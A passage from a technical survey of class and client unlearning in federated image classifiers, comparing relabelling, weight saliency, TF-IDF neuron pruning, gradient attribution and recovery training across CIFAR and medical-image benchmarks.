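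The simplest way to protect accuracy on the retained classes is to mix their samples into the training data. Accuracy on those classes did not collapse in the comparison of labels, where the model trained on retained and forgotten classes together. A client with several classes can mix samples from its own data, but a client that holds only the forgotten class has to rely on other clients.

### Changing only some of the weights

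SalUn, a method from 2024, limits the damage by limiting which weights may change. It computes the gradient of the loss on the forgotten samples and allows relabelling to update only those weights whose gradient exceeds a threshold $\gamma$:

$$m_i = \mathbb{1}\big[\,|\nabla_{\theta_i} \ell(\theta_0; D_F)| > \gamma\,\big], \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, m \odot \nabla \ell$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for a weight that may change and 0 for one that stays fixed, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The selection resembles the first step of neuron zeroing, but SalUn trains the selected weights instead of removing them.

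A weight with a large gradient on the forgotten samples may also matter to other classes. A weight that detects wheels, for example, will have a large gradient for cars and still be needed for trucks. The mask described here uses no retained data, so it cannot distinguish such weights from those that matter only to the forgotten class.

Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, compared SalUn with other forms of relabelling on centrally trained ResNet-18 networks. They removed one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and, separately, ten of the hundred in CIFAR-100. They also included DELETE, a method from 2025 that trains on soft labels: it takes the original model's output on each forgotten image, strikes out the forgotten classes and rescales the rest. The table gives accuracy on test images:

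| Method | CIFAR-10 forget | CIFAR-10 retain | CIFAR-100 forget | CIFAR-100 retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.70% | 93.98% | 74.90% | 75.76% |
| Retrained | 0.00% | 94.71% | 0.00% | 76.31% |
| Random labels | 0.70% | 91.41% | 3.60% | 17.94% |
| Boundary Shrink | 4.20% | 87.23% | 6.40% | 11.19% |
| Boundary Expanding | 0.00% | 93.46% | 4.90% | 76.31% |
| SalUn | 0.00% | 89.09% | 3.70% | 17.27% |
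| DELETE | 0.00% | 94.03% | 0.00% | 73.49% |

Restricting the changes to salient weights did not help here. SalUn forgot slightly more than plain random labels on CIFAR-10 but lost more retain accuracy, and on CIFAR-100 both collapsed. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) holds the network, the learning rate and the proportion of changed weights constant in its comparison, and also concludes that the choice of salient weights does not explain how class unlearning affects a model's internal features.

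The results also reverse the ranking in *Boundary Unlearning*. Nearest labels did worse than random ones on both datasets, and the shadow class did much better than either. The networks and training settings differed, so the advantage of nearest labels seems to depend on details that neither comparison tested separately. After Boundary Shrink, a linear probe in *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) still identified about half of the forgotten class's images, so low forget accuracy does not prove that the network has forgotten the class.

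Both datasets had 5,000 relabelled images, so the number of images does not explain the collapse on CIFAR-100. Ten forgotten classes probably resemble more of the retained classes than a single forgotten class does. The random-label method also trained only on the forgotten samples, so nothing corrected the errors it introduced elsewhere. FedAF without its protective loss failed in much the same way. In a federation, other clients that take part could correct some of these errors by training on the retained classes.

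DELETE keeps most of the accuracy because its labels require less change. For the image with output $(0.94, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01)$, its target is $(0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.17)$. This target preserves the model's ranking of the retained classes, which random labels discard and nearest labels exaggerate.

Ha and colleagues' own method, Spotter, extends this approach by also applying the soft labels to slightly altered copies of the forgotten images. Its retain accuracy was 94.00% on CIFAR-10 and 75.94% on CIFAR-100, with forget accuracies of 0.00% and 0.20%. Adding Spotter's terms to SalUn raised SalUn's retain accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 17% to 48%. Relabelling can come close to retraining on ordinary accuracy, but the random labels used in most descriptions of the method are among the worse choices. These results come from central training. In federated learning, averaging with clients that keep the old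 labels would weaken any of the methods.

### Damage to neighbouring classes

Average accuracy can hide where the damage lies. As in retraining, a step on one image, with features $h$, changes the final layer's scores for another, with features $h'$:

$$\Delta z_j = -\eta\,(p_j - q_j)(h\cdot h' + 1)$$

The change is largest for images whose features resemble those of the relabelled class. If the forgotten class is "car", pictures of trucks are affected more than pictures of frogs.

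In the earlier example, the original model gives a picture of a car 0.90 for "car", 0.06 for "truck" and 0.04 for "airplane". Random labels give each of the nine other classes an average target of 0.11, so at first the "truck" score rises a little. Most of the probability that "car" loses goes to the model's next choices. By the time "car" is down to 0.30, "truck" may be at 0.42, well above its target. From then on, each step lowers the "truck" score on pictures of cars, and also on pictures of trucks, because their features are similar. Retraining raises the "truck" score on both.

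Nearest labels avoid this problem because they keep raising the "truck" score. The model may then mistake images from other neighbouring classes, such as airplanes, for trucks.

To measure the damage on CIFAR-10, Ha and colleagues ranked the retained test images by how close their features were to the average of the forgotten class. Over all retained images, the model trained on random labels was 3.3 points less accurate than the retrained one. The gap was 12.8 points on the nearest tenth and 19.4 points on the nearest 2%, about 180 images. For SalUn, the gaps on the same three sets were 5.6, 10.9 and 17.2 points. DELETE was within a point of the retrained model overall but nearly seven points behind on the nearest 2%.

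A comparison with the original model would have missed much of this. On the nearest 2%, the original model scored 57.8%, while the model trained on random labels scored 61.7%. Many of the original model's errors were probably images that it mistook for the forgotten class. Retraining raised accuracy to 81.1%, and relabelling achieved only a small part of that gain.

Ha and colleagues also propose a score for this kind of damage that needs no retained images. It alters images of the forgotten class slightly and measures how far the unlearned model's output on them is from the original model's output with the forgotten class removed, so a lower score is better. The retrained model scores 0.238, worse than random labels at 0.156, although it is more accurate on neighbouring images. Models that stay close to the original score better. Ha and colleagues state that they do not treat retraining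 as their standard, and the score does not measure distance from the retrained model.

### Whether relabelling is exact

Huang and colleagues classify relabelling as exact unlearning, alongside delete-retrain, while Wei and colleagues classify random labels as approximate unlearning. Wei and colleagues' classification is correct under the definition of exact unlearning, which requires the same distribution of models as retraining.

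If two federations hold identical retained data but different photographs of the forgotten class, retraining without the class gives both the same distribution of models. Relabelling trains on those photographs, so it generally gives the two federations different distributions, at least one of which must differ from the retrained one.

Relabelling would not be equivalent to retraining without the class even if it started from fresh weights, because the forgotten images would still shape the features the network learns. More training would not help either, since the optimum for random labels is to give every retained class equal probability on those images, and a retrained model does not do this.

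Huang and colleagues describe exact methods as those that restore the model to a state in which the data was never used in training. Relabelling does not meet this description either. They may have grouped relabelling with retraining because both use ordinary training rounds and neither edits the weights directly, but this similarity in procedure guarantees nothing about what remains in the model.

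### The likeness to an attack

In a label-flipping attack, a malicious client changes the labels of its own training data so that the shared model learns to misclassify a class. An honest client that relabels its data to forget a class does the same thing. Only its intention and the server's consent differ, and neither is visible in the weights the client returns. The name Relabel-Poison reflects this resemblance.

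Jin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Forgettable Federated Linear Learning with Certified Data Unlearning*, see a security risk in any method that asks a departing client to run a special optimisation and send back the result. If the server wants to remove a client because it suspects an attack, it must trust that same client to carry out the removal. Their examples are gradient ascent and similar methods, but the objection applies equally to relabelling. Their own method avoids this risk by letting the server compute a Newton step from gradients it already has, although it removes whole clients and requires a special form of training from the start.

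To guard against attacks, some servers discard updates that differ sharply from those of other clients. This filter would also tend to block an honest single-client request, because that client's update trains the model to forget a class that all the other clients' updates reinforce. The server could make an exception for announced requests, but an attacker could announce one too. A federation-wide request is less likely to trigger the filter, because every client that holds the class pushes the model in the same direction.

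## Finding and zeroing the neurons that carry the class

Neuron zeroing edits the model's weights directly, unlike delete-retrain and relabelling. In image recognition, it usually targets channels. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the image, and each filter produces one channel, a map of how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each position.

Some channels respond to recognisable things. Wang and colleagues looked at the thirteenth convolutional layer of VGG16, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection. One channel responded to heads, which helps to identify animals. Another responded to lettering, which helps to identify airliners and digital watches, and stayed mostly inactive on cats and dogs. Zeroing works best if a class has some channels largely to itself, but the lettering channel helps to identify two unrelated classes.

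### Average activation

The simplest score is a channel's average response to the class:

$$a_{c,j} = \frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x\in X_c} \frac{1}{P}\sum_{u=1}^{P} \max\big(0,\, o_{j,u}(x)\big)$$

Here $X_c$ is the set of images of class $c$, and $o_{j,u}(x)$ is the output of channel $j$ at position $u$ of its map, which has $P$ positions. Negative outputs count as zero because the network discards them before the next layer.

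Huang and colleagues use this kind of score when they describe neuron zeroing, but it favours channels that respond to everything. A channel that detects edges will rank high for cars, but also for trucks, frogs and ships, so zeroing it harms recognition of all of them.

### TF-IDF

Wang and colleagues borrowed a remedy from text search. Ranking documents by how often they contain a query word gives too much weight to words like "the", which occur everywhere. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) multiplies a word's frequency in a document by a factor that shrinks as more documents contain the word. In Wang and colleagues' version, each class is a document and each channel is a word. The procedure has six steps:

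1. Each participating client runs its own images through the model and computes $a_{c,j}$ for every class and channel.
2. It sends these averages to the server. For a layer with 64 channels and ten classes, that makes 640 numbers.
3. The server averages them over the clients, which gives a table $A_{c,j}$ for each layer.
4. It computes a TF-IDF score for every channel with respect to the forgotten class.
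5. It zeroes a fixed share of the channels, those with the highest scores.
6. The clients download the pruned model and train it on the retained classes.

The term frequency is the channel's share of the layer's total activation on the forgotten class:

$$\mathrm{TF}_{c,j} = \frac{A_{c,j}}{\sum_i A_{c,i}}$$

The second factor depends on how many classes use the channel. A channel counts as active for a class if its activation is at least the average over all channels in the layer. With $K$ classes, of which $n_j$ activate channel $j$,

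$$\mathrm{IDF}_j = \log\frac{1+K}{1+n_j}$$

The score is the product of the two. Take two channels in a ten-class model, using natural logarithms:

| | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| TF for the forgotten class | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Classes for which it is active | 1 | 9 |
| IDF | log(11/2) = 1.70 | log(11/10) = 0.095 |
| Score | 0.136 | 0.011 |

Channel B fires more strongly on the forgotten class, so ranking channels by average activation would put it first. TF-IDF gives channel A a score about twelve times as high as B's, so the server cuts A and probably keeps B. Any channel that is active for all ten classes has an IDF of log(11/11), or zero.

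However, the yes-or-no test for activity can miss that a channel responds to several classes. In a layer with 16 channels, the threshold is the average share of activation, 1/16 or 0.0625. Suppose channel A has a share of 0.08 for the forgotten class and 0.06 for each of the nine others. It still counts as active for only one class and keeps its IDF of 1.70, so the server cuts it, even though it responds nearly as strongly to the other classes.

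Wang and colleagues average over clients, assuming that images of one class produce similar high-level features on every client, so that a small group of clients can represent the rest. This is reasonable under label skew, the only kind of difference between clients in their experiments. Under feature shift, a channel that responds only to chalkboard zeros may have a high activation at one school and almost none elsewhere, and averaging would hide that high activation.

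### Gradient attribution

Neither score accounts for how later layers use a channel. A channel can respond strongly to cars and still lower the final layer's score for "car". Huang and colleagues' own method, FedCCCU, instead measures how much a neuron contributes to the probability of the class. It adapts DEPN, a technique for finding neurons that hold private information in language models.

Let $\beta$ be the neuron's activation on image $x$, and let $P(c\mid x,\alpha)$ be the probability of class $c$ when somebody sets that activation to $\alpha$ and lets the rest of the network run as usual. Adding up the gradient as the activation rises from 0 to $\beta$ gives

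$$\int_0^{\beta} \frac{\partial P(c\mid x,\alpha)}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha = P(c\mid x,\beta) - P(c\mid x,0)$$

which is the probability that the class would lose if the neuron fell silent. The gradient at $\beta$ alone would be a poor guide, because it is close to zero whenever the model is already almost certain of the class.

Computers approximate the integral with a Riemann sum, which evaluates the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced activations:

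$$\mathrm{Att}(x) \approx \frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\partial P\big(c\mid x,\tfrac{i}{m}\beta\big)}{\partial \alpha}$$

Suppose $\beta = 2$, $m = 4$ and the four gradients are 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.15. They add up to 0.6, and multiplying by 2/4 gives an attribution of 0.30.

Huang and colleagues print the integral with an extra $\beta$ in front, which makes it $\beta$ times as large as the quantity their sum approximates. The factor would be correct if the integral ran from 0 to 1, over the fraction of the activation. The discrepancy can change the ranking. In the example, the printed integral gives 0.60. A second neuron with an activation of 0.5 and a true contribution of 0.40 would get 0.20 and rank below the first, even though it contributes more to the class. They presumably computed the sum, which ranks the two neurons correctly.

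Each client averages the attributions over its samples and sends the server the positions and scores of the top neurons for each class. Unlike TF-IDF, the score itself has no term for the other classes, so a neuron that supports both "car" and "truck" can rank first.

In *Update Selective Parameters*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measure the effect of removing channels directly by ablation, which means switching channels off and observing how the classification of the forgotten class changes. They then retrain only the most influential channels on samples with wrong labels instead of zeroing them, so their method combines the scoring step of neuron zeroing with relabelling.

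Testing one neuron at a time can miss neurons that duplicate each other. If two channels both detect wheels, silencing either one changes little, so both get low scores. *Federated Model Synchronization for Diagnostic Redefinition through a Novel Selective Parameter Unlearning* (2026), which concerns medical images, reduces this problem with an idea from game theory, the Shapley value, which averages a player's contribution over many possible teams. The paper's method switches off a random part of the weights, multiplies each remaining weight by its gradient on the forgotten class, and adds up the results over repeated random selections. A wheel detector then gets a high score in the trials where its duplicate is off.

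### What happens to the weights

A channel has incoming weights, which form its filter, and outgoing weights, through which the next layer uses it. In simplified form its contribution is

$$v \cdot \max(0,\, w\cdot x)$$

where $w$ stands for the incoming weights, $v$ for the outgoing ones and $x$ here for the channel's input. Setting either to zero silences the channel, but the choice matters if training continues. With $v=0$ and $w$ unchanged, the gradient for $v$ is generally not zero, because the filter still responds to its pattern. Training can reconnect it, and the old detector comes back intact. With both at zero, neither receives a gradient and the channel stays silent. Wang and colleagues remove both sides and also exclude the zeroed weights from further training.

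The method in *Federated Model Synchronization* gives weaker guarantees. Each client that holds the class selects and zeroes its own highest-scoring weights, trains on its retained samples, and returns the result for averaging. If six of ten clients zero a weight of 0.5 and the other four leave it unchanged, the average is 0.2. The procedure also does nothing to keep a zeroed weight at zero while the client trains.

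Wei and colleagues' method, FedMemPrune, replaces the selected weights with new random values, so the network stays at full size and the reset weights can learn something new. Zeroing permanently removes some of the model's capacity, but losing a few per cent of its channels should rarely matter because the task has become easier.

### How much to cut

Wang and colleagues cut 5% of the channels of a ResNet for CIFAR-10 and 10% for CIFAR-100. For VGG networks, they cut 10% and 15%, respectively. They set these shares by hand, and the scores provide no cutoff.

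*Federated Model Synchronization* compared zeroing 1% and 2% of individual weights to remove the muscle and stroma classes from PathMNIST, a set of colon-tissue images in nine classes. The larger share lowered forget accuracy by only 1.3 points, from 3.2% to 1.9%, but lowered retain accuracy by 4.5 points, from 86.8% to 82.3%.

Wei and colleagues tested a wider range for the removal of a whole client from ten, using CIFAR-10 with label skew. Recovery training followed every reset:

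| Share of weights reset | Accuracy on the removed client's data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| 20% | 87.4% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 80.7% | 75.4% |
| 60% | 78.7% | 73.5% |
| Retrained reference | 80.4% | 74.9% |

Without a reset, further training left most of the client's influence in place. Resetting 40% of the weights came closest to the retrained model, and resetting 60% was too much. But choosing 40% by this comparison requires the retrained model, which the method is meant to make unnecessary. Wei and colleagues therefore suggest a gradient-based rule that resets weights whose importance to the retained data is below about $10^{-6}$. For CIFAR-10, the rule reset 30% to 40% of the weights, close to the shares they had found by experiment. Such a specific threshold will probably need adjusting for other networks.

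To forget a class, they reset only 20%, reasoning that different classes have less in common than different clients' images of the same classes.

### Why the retained classes suffer

Classes share features, so cutting a feature affects every class that uses it. Xu and colleagues object to TF-IDF pruning for this reason, since removing a channel also erases information about the remaining data. In Wang and colleagues' tests with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, retain accuracy fell from 83.33% to 20.79% after the server cut 5% of the channels. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 50.01% to 5.38%.

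Their test with two forgotten classes shows more clearly what the scores select. They cut the channels for one class, measured accuracy on both classes together, and then cut the channels for the other. For airplanes and trucks, the first cut reduced combined accuracy from 88.70% to 2.10%. The two classes have equal numbers of test images, so accuracy on the class not yet targeted was at most 4.20%. For airplanes and dogs, the same calculation gives a maximum of 0.50%. The first cut was therefore hardly selective, since it almost completely disabled the other class too.

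For the same reason, the 0% forget accuracy immediately after zeroing is weak evidence. Two of the eight networks in the CIFAR-10 test had a retain accuracy of exactly 11.11%, or one in nine, which a model would score by giving every image the same retained label.

The damage depends on which layers lose weights. Early layers detect edges and textures that nearly every class needs, whereas later layers respond to more specific combinations of these features. *Federated Model Synchronization* also tested zeroing the single layer with the highest total score for debris, another PathMNIST class. Forget accuracy fell to 0%, but retain accuracy fell to 43.4%, compared with 86.0% for TF-IDF pruning and 88.8% for the study's own selection of weights. In Wei and colleagues' tests on removing a client, test accuracy after recovery was 72.9% with resets in the shallow layers and 74.7% with resets in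 the deep layers, compared with 74.8% for retraining. However, the deep resets left more of the client's samples memorised.

One response is to separate the classes before removing anything. *Jellyfish* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) first trains the model with a penalty on the number of channels that the forgotten class activates in the last convolutional layer. If the penalty reduces that number from 40 to five, a later change to those five channels should affect fewer other classes. The method then trains the model to forget the class and can add a repair phase. It uses synthetic noise patterns instead of real images throughout, so clients do not have to hand over the data they want removed.

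The penalty covers only the forgotten class. It can concentrate the model's response to cars in five channels, but the model may still use those channels for trucks. Some earlier methods restrict every class to its own channels during the original training. This separates the classes more thoroughly, but it must be done before anyone requests a removal.

### Recovery training

After zeroing a class for the whole federation, the clients resume ordinary rounds of training on their retained data. Wang and colleagues' results with ResNet-20, published in 2021, show how much this changes:

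| | Original | After zeroing | After recovery | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, forget accuracy | 91.50% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, retain accuracy | 83.33% | 20.79% | 86.40% | 86.33% |
| CIFAR-100, forget accuracy | 54.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, retain accuracy | 50.01% | 5.38% | 57.17% | 57.11% |

The other seven networks recovered just as well, with final retain accuracy within about one point of the retrained model's on both datasets. The success rates of membership inference attacks differed by at most 0.63 percentage points between the two kinds of model.

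The pruned model's accuracy closely matches that of a retrained model partly because Wang and colleagues continue recovery training until the pruned model reaches a target accuracy. The match therefore mainly shows that the pruned model can reach that target. It does so in far fewer rounds than a model trained from scratch, so zeroing must have left much of the useful structure intact.

Most of the damage was probably a mismatch between layers. The remaining 95% of the channels still detect the same patterns, but each layer now receives inputs that differ from those it learned to use, and the errors build up through the network. ResNets also rescale their channels with averages collected during training, which no longer fit once channels are removed. Recovery training can correct both problems without relearning the features.

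Recovery takes longer when clients hold different classes. In a separate test with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, retain accuracy reached 80.13% after 113 rounds when the data were evenly spread across clients, but only 66.87% after 181 rounds when each group of clients held a single class. The test includes no retrained model for the skewed case, so it is unclear how much of the lower accuracy comes from pruning and how much from the skew, which makes any federated training harder.

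Recovery also contributes to forgetting, because it continues training without the class. Such training alone was too slow in Guo and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. Zeroing the neurons beforehand destroys the old outputs, so the later rounds build new ones from data that no longer contain the class.

After gentler zeroing, recovery training can restore some of the model's ability to recognise the forgotten class. *Federated Model Synchronization* measured this on chest X-rays in four classes, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many images of a class the model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label. The original model scored between 0.89 and 0.92 on each class. Zeroing alone lowered the removed class's score to between 0.21 and 0.31, depending on the class. Recovery raised it for all four classes, to between 0.25 and 0.34, probably because training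 on the retained classes repaired features that the forgotten class also used.

When the request comes from a single client, however, the model relearns the class during recovery because the other clients still hold samples of it. Retraining from scratch would have the same effect.

### Current results on medical images

Chen and Shu tested TF-IDF pruning in their August 2026 benchmark. They divided each dataset among 20 clients with strong label skew, cut the highest-scoring tenth of the model's internal features, and gave every method five recovery rounds. The table shows retain accuracy after one class was removed. It includes FedQUIT, which trains the model to match its own earlier outputs with the forgotten class suppressed, much as DELETE does.

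| Method | Blood cells | Abdominal CT | Colon tissue | Retinal scans | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 64.0% | 71.9% | 58.9% | 51.2% | 63.6% |
| TF-IDF pruning | 65.0% | 71.9% | 57.9% | 51.4% | 62.1% |
| FedQUIT | 64.9% | 71.3% | 58.1% | 51.7% | 57.3% |
| FedCARE | 27.3% | 8.5% | 18.7% | 51.1% | 13.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 7.8% | 5.9% | 12.4% | 37.3% | 14.4% |

Forget accuracy was close to zero throughout. Pruning stayed within 1.5 points of retraining on all five datasets, and on endoscopy images it did clearly better than FedQUIT. Its one-point lead over retraining on blood cells means little because repeated runs varied by about seven points there.

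Recovery training alone cannot explain pruning's good result, because gradient ascent had the same five rounds and still ended with a ruined model on every dataset. Pruning must have done less damage, or damage that was easier to repair. Chen and Shu do not report accuracy before recovery, so we cannot tell which from the table.

The results for single classes in *Federated Model Synchronization* are less favourable to TF-IDF. The study removed each of the nine PathMNIST classes in turn from a federation of ten clients. The table gives the range of F1 scores over the nine removals:

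| Model | Forgotten class | Retained classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.74–0.85 | 0.86–0.88 |
| Continued training only | 0.71–0.83 | 0.87–0.88 |
| Retrained | 0.00–0.01 | 0.87–0.90 |
| TF-IDF pruning | 0.03–0.13 | 0.85–0.88 |
| Selected weights, no recovery | 0.01–0.08 | 0.82–0.84 |
| Selected weights, with recovery | 0.01–0.05 | 0.88–0.90 |

After TF-IDF pruning, models kept a small but measurable ability to recognise the class, whereas retraining left practically none. They kept much more of it on the chest X-rays, with F1 scores of 0.32 to 0.38. X-rays of different lung conditions look alike, so few channels are likely to be specific to one condition. The study's own method left F1 scores nearly as high, at 0.25 to 0.34.

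These scores differ from the zeros in Wang and colleagues' tables, perhaps partly because recovery was shorter. TF-IDF pruning had only four or five recovery rounds on PathMNIST, compared with more than a hundred in Wang and colleagues' test on evenly spread data. However, five rounds were enough in Chen and Shu's benchmark, which also included PathMNIST, under the name "colon tissue". The two studies used different networks, image sizes and measures, so the cause remains uncertain.

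FedMemPrune uses the retained data to choose which weights to reset. The clients compute the gradients of the loss on that data, the server averages them, and the weights with the smallest averages get new random values. The method needs no images of the forgotten class, so it still works after the clients have deleted them. TF-IDF and attribution both need those images to compute their scores.

Wei and colleagues zeroed neurons to remove one CIFAR-10 class from a model trained across ten clients. Forget accuracy was 0%. With evenly distributed data, test accuracy was 68.5%, compared with 67.5% for retraining. Under label skew, it was 71.3%, compared with 68.4% for retraining.

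Their explanation is that weights with small gradients on the retained data are the ones that hold information specific to the removed data. This is doubtful for a fully trained model. Let $g_r$ and $g_f$ be the average gradients on the $n_r$ retained and $n_f$ forgotten samples. At a minimum of the overall loss the two contributions cancel:

$$n_r\, g_r + n_f\, g_f = 0$$

At an exact minimum of the training loss, a weight with a small gradient on the retained data also has a small gradient on the forgotten data, so the rule would not single out weights that matter only to the forgotten class. Real training stops short of an exact minimum, so the rule could still find some of these weights. But the reset may work mainly because it disrupts the network so much that the following rounds amount to partial retraining, a description Wei and colleagues consider apt.

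### Damage from the cut and damage from skipping recovery

Zeroing the neurons causes all of the accuracy loss seen immediately afterwards. The important measure of the method is how much of that loss remains, relative to the retrained model, after the clients have trained again.

Recovery repaired nearly all of the damage that pruning did to the retained classes. Pruning ResNet-20 lowered accuracy on these classes by 62.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 44.6 points on CIFAR-100, and recovery reversed the full loss on both datasets. On PathMNIST, zeroing selected weights lowered the average F1 score of the retained classes by about 0.04, and recovery brought it to 0.01 above the retrained model. Among the pruning results with recovery, the largest remaining losses were 1.5 points of accuracy on Chen and Shu's endoscopy images and about 0.02 in F1 for TF-IDF on PathMNIST.

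The model needs the repair even when the weights to reset are chosen cautiously. Wei and colleagues reset about 5% of a model's weights without any further training, then tested it on the data of the client they wanted to remove. They grouped these samples by how much the model's ability to classify them depended on that client. The least dependent group should have kept nearly all its accuracy, because the other clients' data supported the same predictions. Its accuracy was 52% when they reset the weights least important to the retained data, and 29% when they reset those most important to the removed client's data. The first choice did considerably less damage but still left about half of the group misclassified.

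These averages may hide lasting damage to the classes most similar to the forgotten one, as they did for relabelling. Wang and colleagues checked individual classes in several of their models and found that they differed from retraining by at most 0.59 points. This suggests that long recovery on CIFAR-10 leaves little such damage, but nobody has shown the same for five rounds of recovery on X-rays.

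Recovery training also requires clients with retained data to take part, including clients that never asked for a removal. Huang and colleagues describe no recovery training after zeroing in their comparison of the three methods, so the accuracy they report on retained data reflects damage that a few more rounds might have repaired.

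## The three routes when only one client acts

Huang and colleagues compared deletion, relabelling and zeroing in federations where one client asks to remove class 0 and no other client retrains. They kept the other clients out of retraining because full retraining makes every client work for a request that most of them never made. The clients' data differ by feature shift.

### The design and the results

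The digit federation has nine clients. Clients 1 to 3 hold MNIST (clean handwritten digits), clients 4 to 6 hold SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and clients 7 to 9 hold USPS (digits scanned from envelopes). Two other federations have ten clients each. In one, five clients hold small CIFAR-10 pictures and five hold larger ImageNet photographs of the same nine classes. In the other, five clients hold CIFAR-100 and five hold ImageNet, with 65 classes in common.

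Client 1 always makes the request. After deletion or relabelling, the server averages client 1's new weights with those of the other clients, which keep the original model.

| Task | Accuracy | Original | Delete | Relabel | Zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Global | 94.09% | 95.70% | 95.59% | 87.16% |
| Digits | Class 0, client 1 | 98.95% | 97.90% | 96.50% | 0.00% |
| 9 classes | Global | 90.88% | 88.46% | 88.62% | 73.66% |
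| 9 classes | Class 0, client 1 | 94.33% | 82.77% | 83.67% | 7.94% |
| 65 classes | Global | 69.46% | 72.99% | 69.90% | 60.31% |
| 65 classes | Class 0, client 1 | 62.86% | 45.71% | 51.43% | 0.00% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that delete-retrain and relabelling fail to make the model forget the class, and that zeroing succeeds but does too much damage elsewhere. The figures are sound enough to show that the first two routes changed little, but they don't establish whether those routes should have changed more.

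### How averaging weakens one client's change

If client 1 changes its weights by $\Delta$ and the other clients send back the original weights, the averaged weights change by only $\Delta$ times client 1's share of the average. With nine equal clients, that is one ninth of $\Delta$.

More rounds hardly help if the other clients go on sending the original weights. Let $p$ be client 1's share of the average and $d_t$ the distance that the global model has moved after $t$ rounds. If client 1 adds the same $\Delta$ in every round, then

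$$d_{t+1} = p\,(d_t + \Delta)$$

which settles at $p\Delta/(1-p)$. With nine equal clients that is one eighth of $\Delta$, barely more than after the first round. The outcome would be different if the others returned the latest global model unchanged. Each round would then add another $p\Delta$, and forgetting would be about nine times slower but would have no such ceiling. Huang and colleagues write that the other clients "retain their pretrained global model", which suggests the version with the ceiling, although they also mention averaging until convergence.

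A ninth of the change can still alter some predictions. Take an image on which the score for class 0 leads the next class by 8 in the original model and trails it by 4 in client 1's relabelled model. If only the final layer has changed, the average model's lead is

$$\tfrac{8}{9}\times 8 - \tfrac{1}{9}\times 4 \approx 6.7$$

and the answer stays the same. An image with an original lead of only 0.4 would flip, because $\tfrac{8}{9}\times 0.4 - \tfrac{1}{9}\times 4$ is negative. One client's change therefore affects mainly the images that the model had found difficult.

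However, the clients did not have equal amounts of data. The number of images each one had can be estimated from the published percentages, which correspond to whole numbers of images. Client 1's class-0 scores in the nine-class task are consistent with 441 images, and those of clients 2 to 5 with 18, 185, 185 and 171. These add up to 1,000, the size of each class in the CIFAR-10 test set. Client 1 had a similar share, around 42%, of the other CIFAR-10 classes.

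If the training data followed the same split and the server weighted clients by their number of samples, client 1 had roughly a quarter of the total weight in the nine-class task and about an eighth in the digit task. This would help explain why deletion lowered client 1's class-0 accuracy by 11.6 points in the nine-class task but by only one point, or three images out of 286, in the digit task.

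Delete-retrain also forgets slowly, even when every client trains without the class, so client 1's own model may still have recognised class 0 before the server averaged it with the others. Relabelling makes a client's model forget much faster, so its weak result is more likely due to averaging.

Neuron zeroing seems to have been applied without averaging, since Huang and colleagues describe it as an edit to the global model. If client 1 had zeroed the neurons in its own copy and that copy had been averaged with eight unchanged ones, a weight of 0.5 would have fallen only to 0.44. The comparison thus sets two changes diluted by averaging against one applied at full strength, and this difference may account for much of zeroing's advantage in forgetting.

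### Whether high accuracy on class 0 is a failure

When only client 1 asks to forget class 0, a correctly retrained model should still learn it from the other clients' samples. A class-0 accuracy of 97.90% on digits may therefore be correct.

Huang and colleagues give no result for a model retrained from scratch by all clients on the remaining data, so their experiment doesn't show what the correct figure is. They call delete-retrain the "gold standard", but in the version they ran, eight or nine clients start with weights that client 1's deleted samples helped to shape, so the retraining isn't exact.

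Other experiments give an idea of the missing figure. Wei and colleagues removed one of ten clients from a CIFAR-10 federation whose clients all held similar data. The retrained model still classified 90.3% of the removed client's samples correctly, about ten percentage points more than under label skew.

The correct figure also depends heavily on which other clients hold the class. Chen and Shu removed one of 20 clients from a federation trained on abdominal CT images. With mild label skew, the retrained model scored 82.0% on the departed client's data. With strong skew it scored 8.1%, but the original model had scored only 14.8%. A low score after removal can mean that the original model had learned the class poorly.

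In Huang and colleagues' nine-class task, deletion may even have lowered accuracy too much. The table below pools their per-client results by type of image:

| Class-0 images | Original | Delete | Relabel | Zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 classes, CIFAR-10 clients | 94.9% | 83.6% | 84.0% | 8.4% |
| 9 classes, ImageNet clients | 91.7% | 81.1% | 81.9% | 17.0% |
| 65 classes, CIFAR-100 clients | 67% | 53% | 61% | 0% |
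| 65 classes, ImageNet clients | 74% | 73% | 74% | 0% |

With nine classes, deletion by a CIFAR-10 client lowered the ImageNet clients' accuracy on class 0 by nearly 11 points, though none of them had asked for a removal. A retrained reference would have kept all their class-0 images, so its accuracy on those images would probably not have fallen so far. With 65 classes, the loss was confined to the CIFAR-100 clients, as expected under feature shift, but each group in that test had only about 100 class-0 images.

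Some of these losses may come from training only one client rather than from deleting the class, because training one client pulls the model towards that client's data, whatever they contain. A control run, in which client 1 trained for just as long on all its samples, including class 0, would have separated the two effects.

Class-0 accuracy is also the wrong measure for this request. The CIFAR-10 counts match the test set, so the accuracies were measured on images that no client trained on. Removing one client's samples may barely change accuracy on such images, as with the bird classifier that Romandini and colleagues trained.

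Even an average over the client's training images obscures most of the effect. Wei and colleagues grouped the removed client's samples by how much they depended on that client. In the federation with similar clients, the retrained model's accuracy was 12.8% on the 5% of samples that depended most on the client and 99.1% on the 80% that depended least. A method that erased the right traces would reproduce this difference, but random mistakes across all the client's samples could produce the same average without it.

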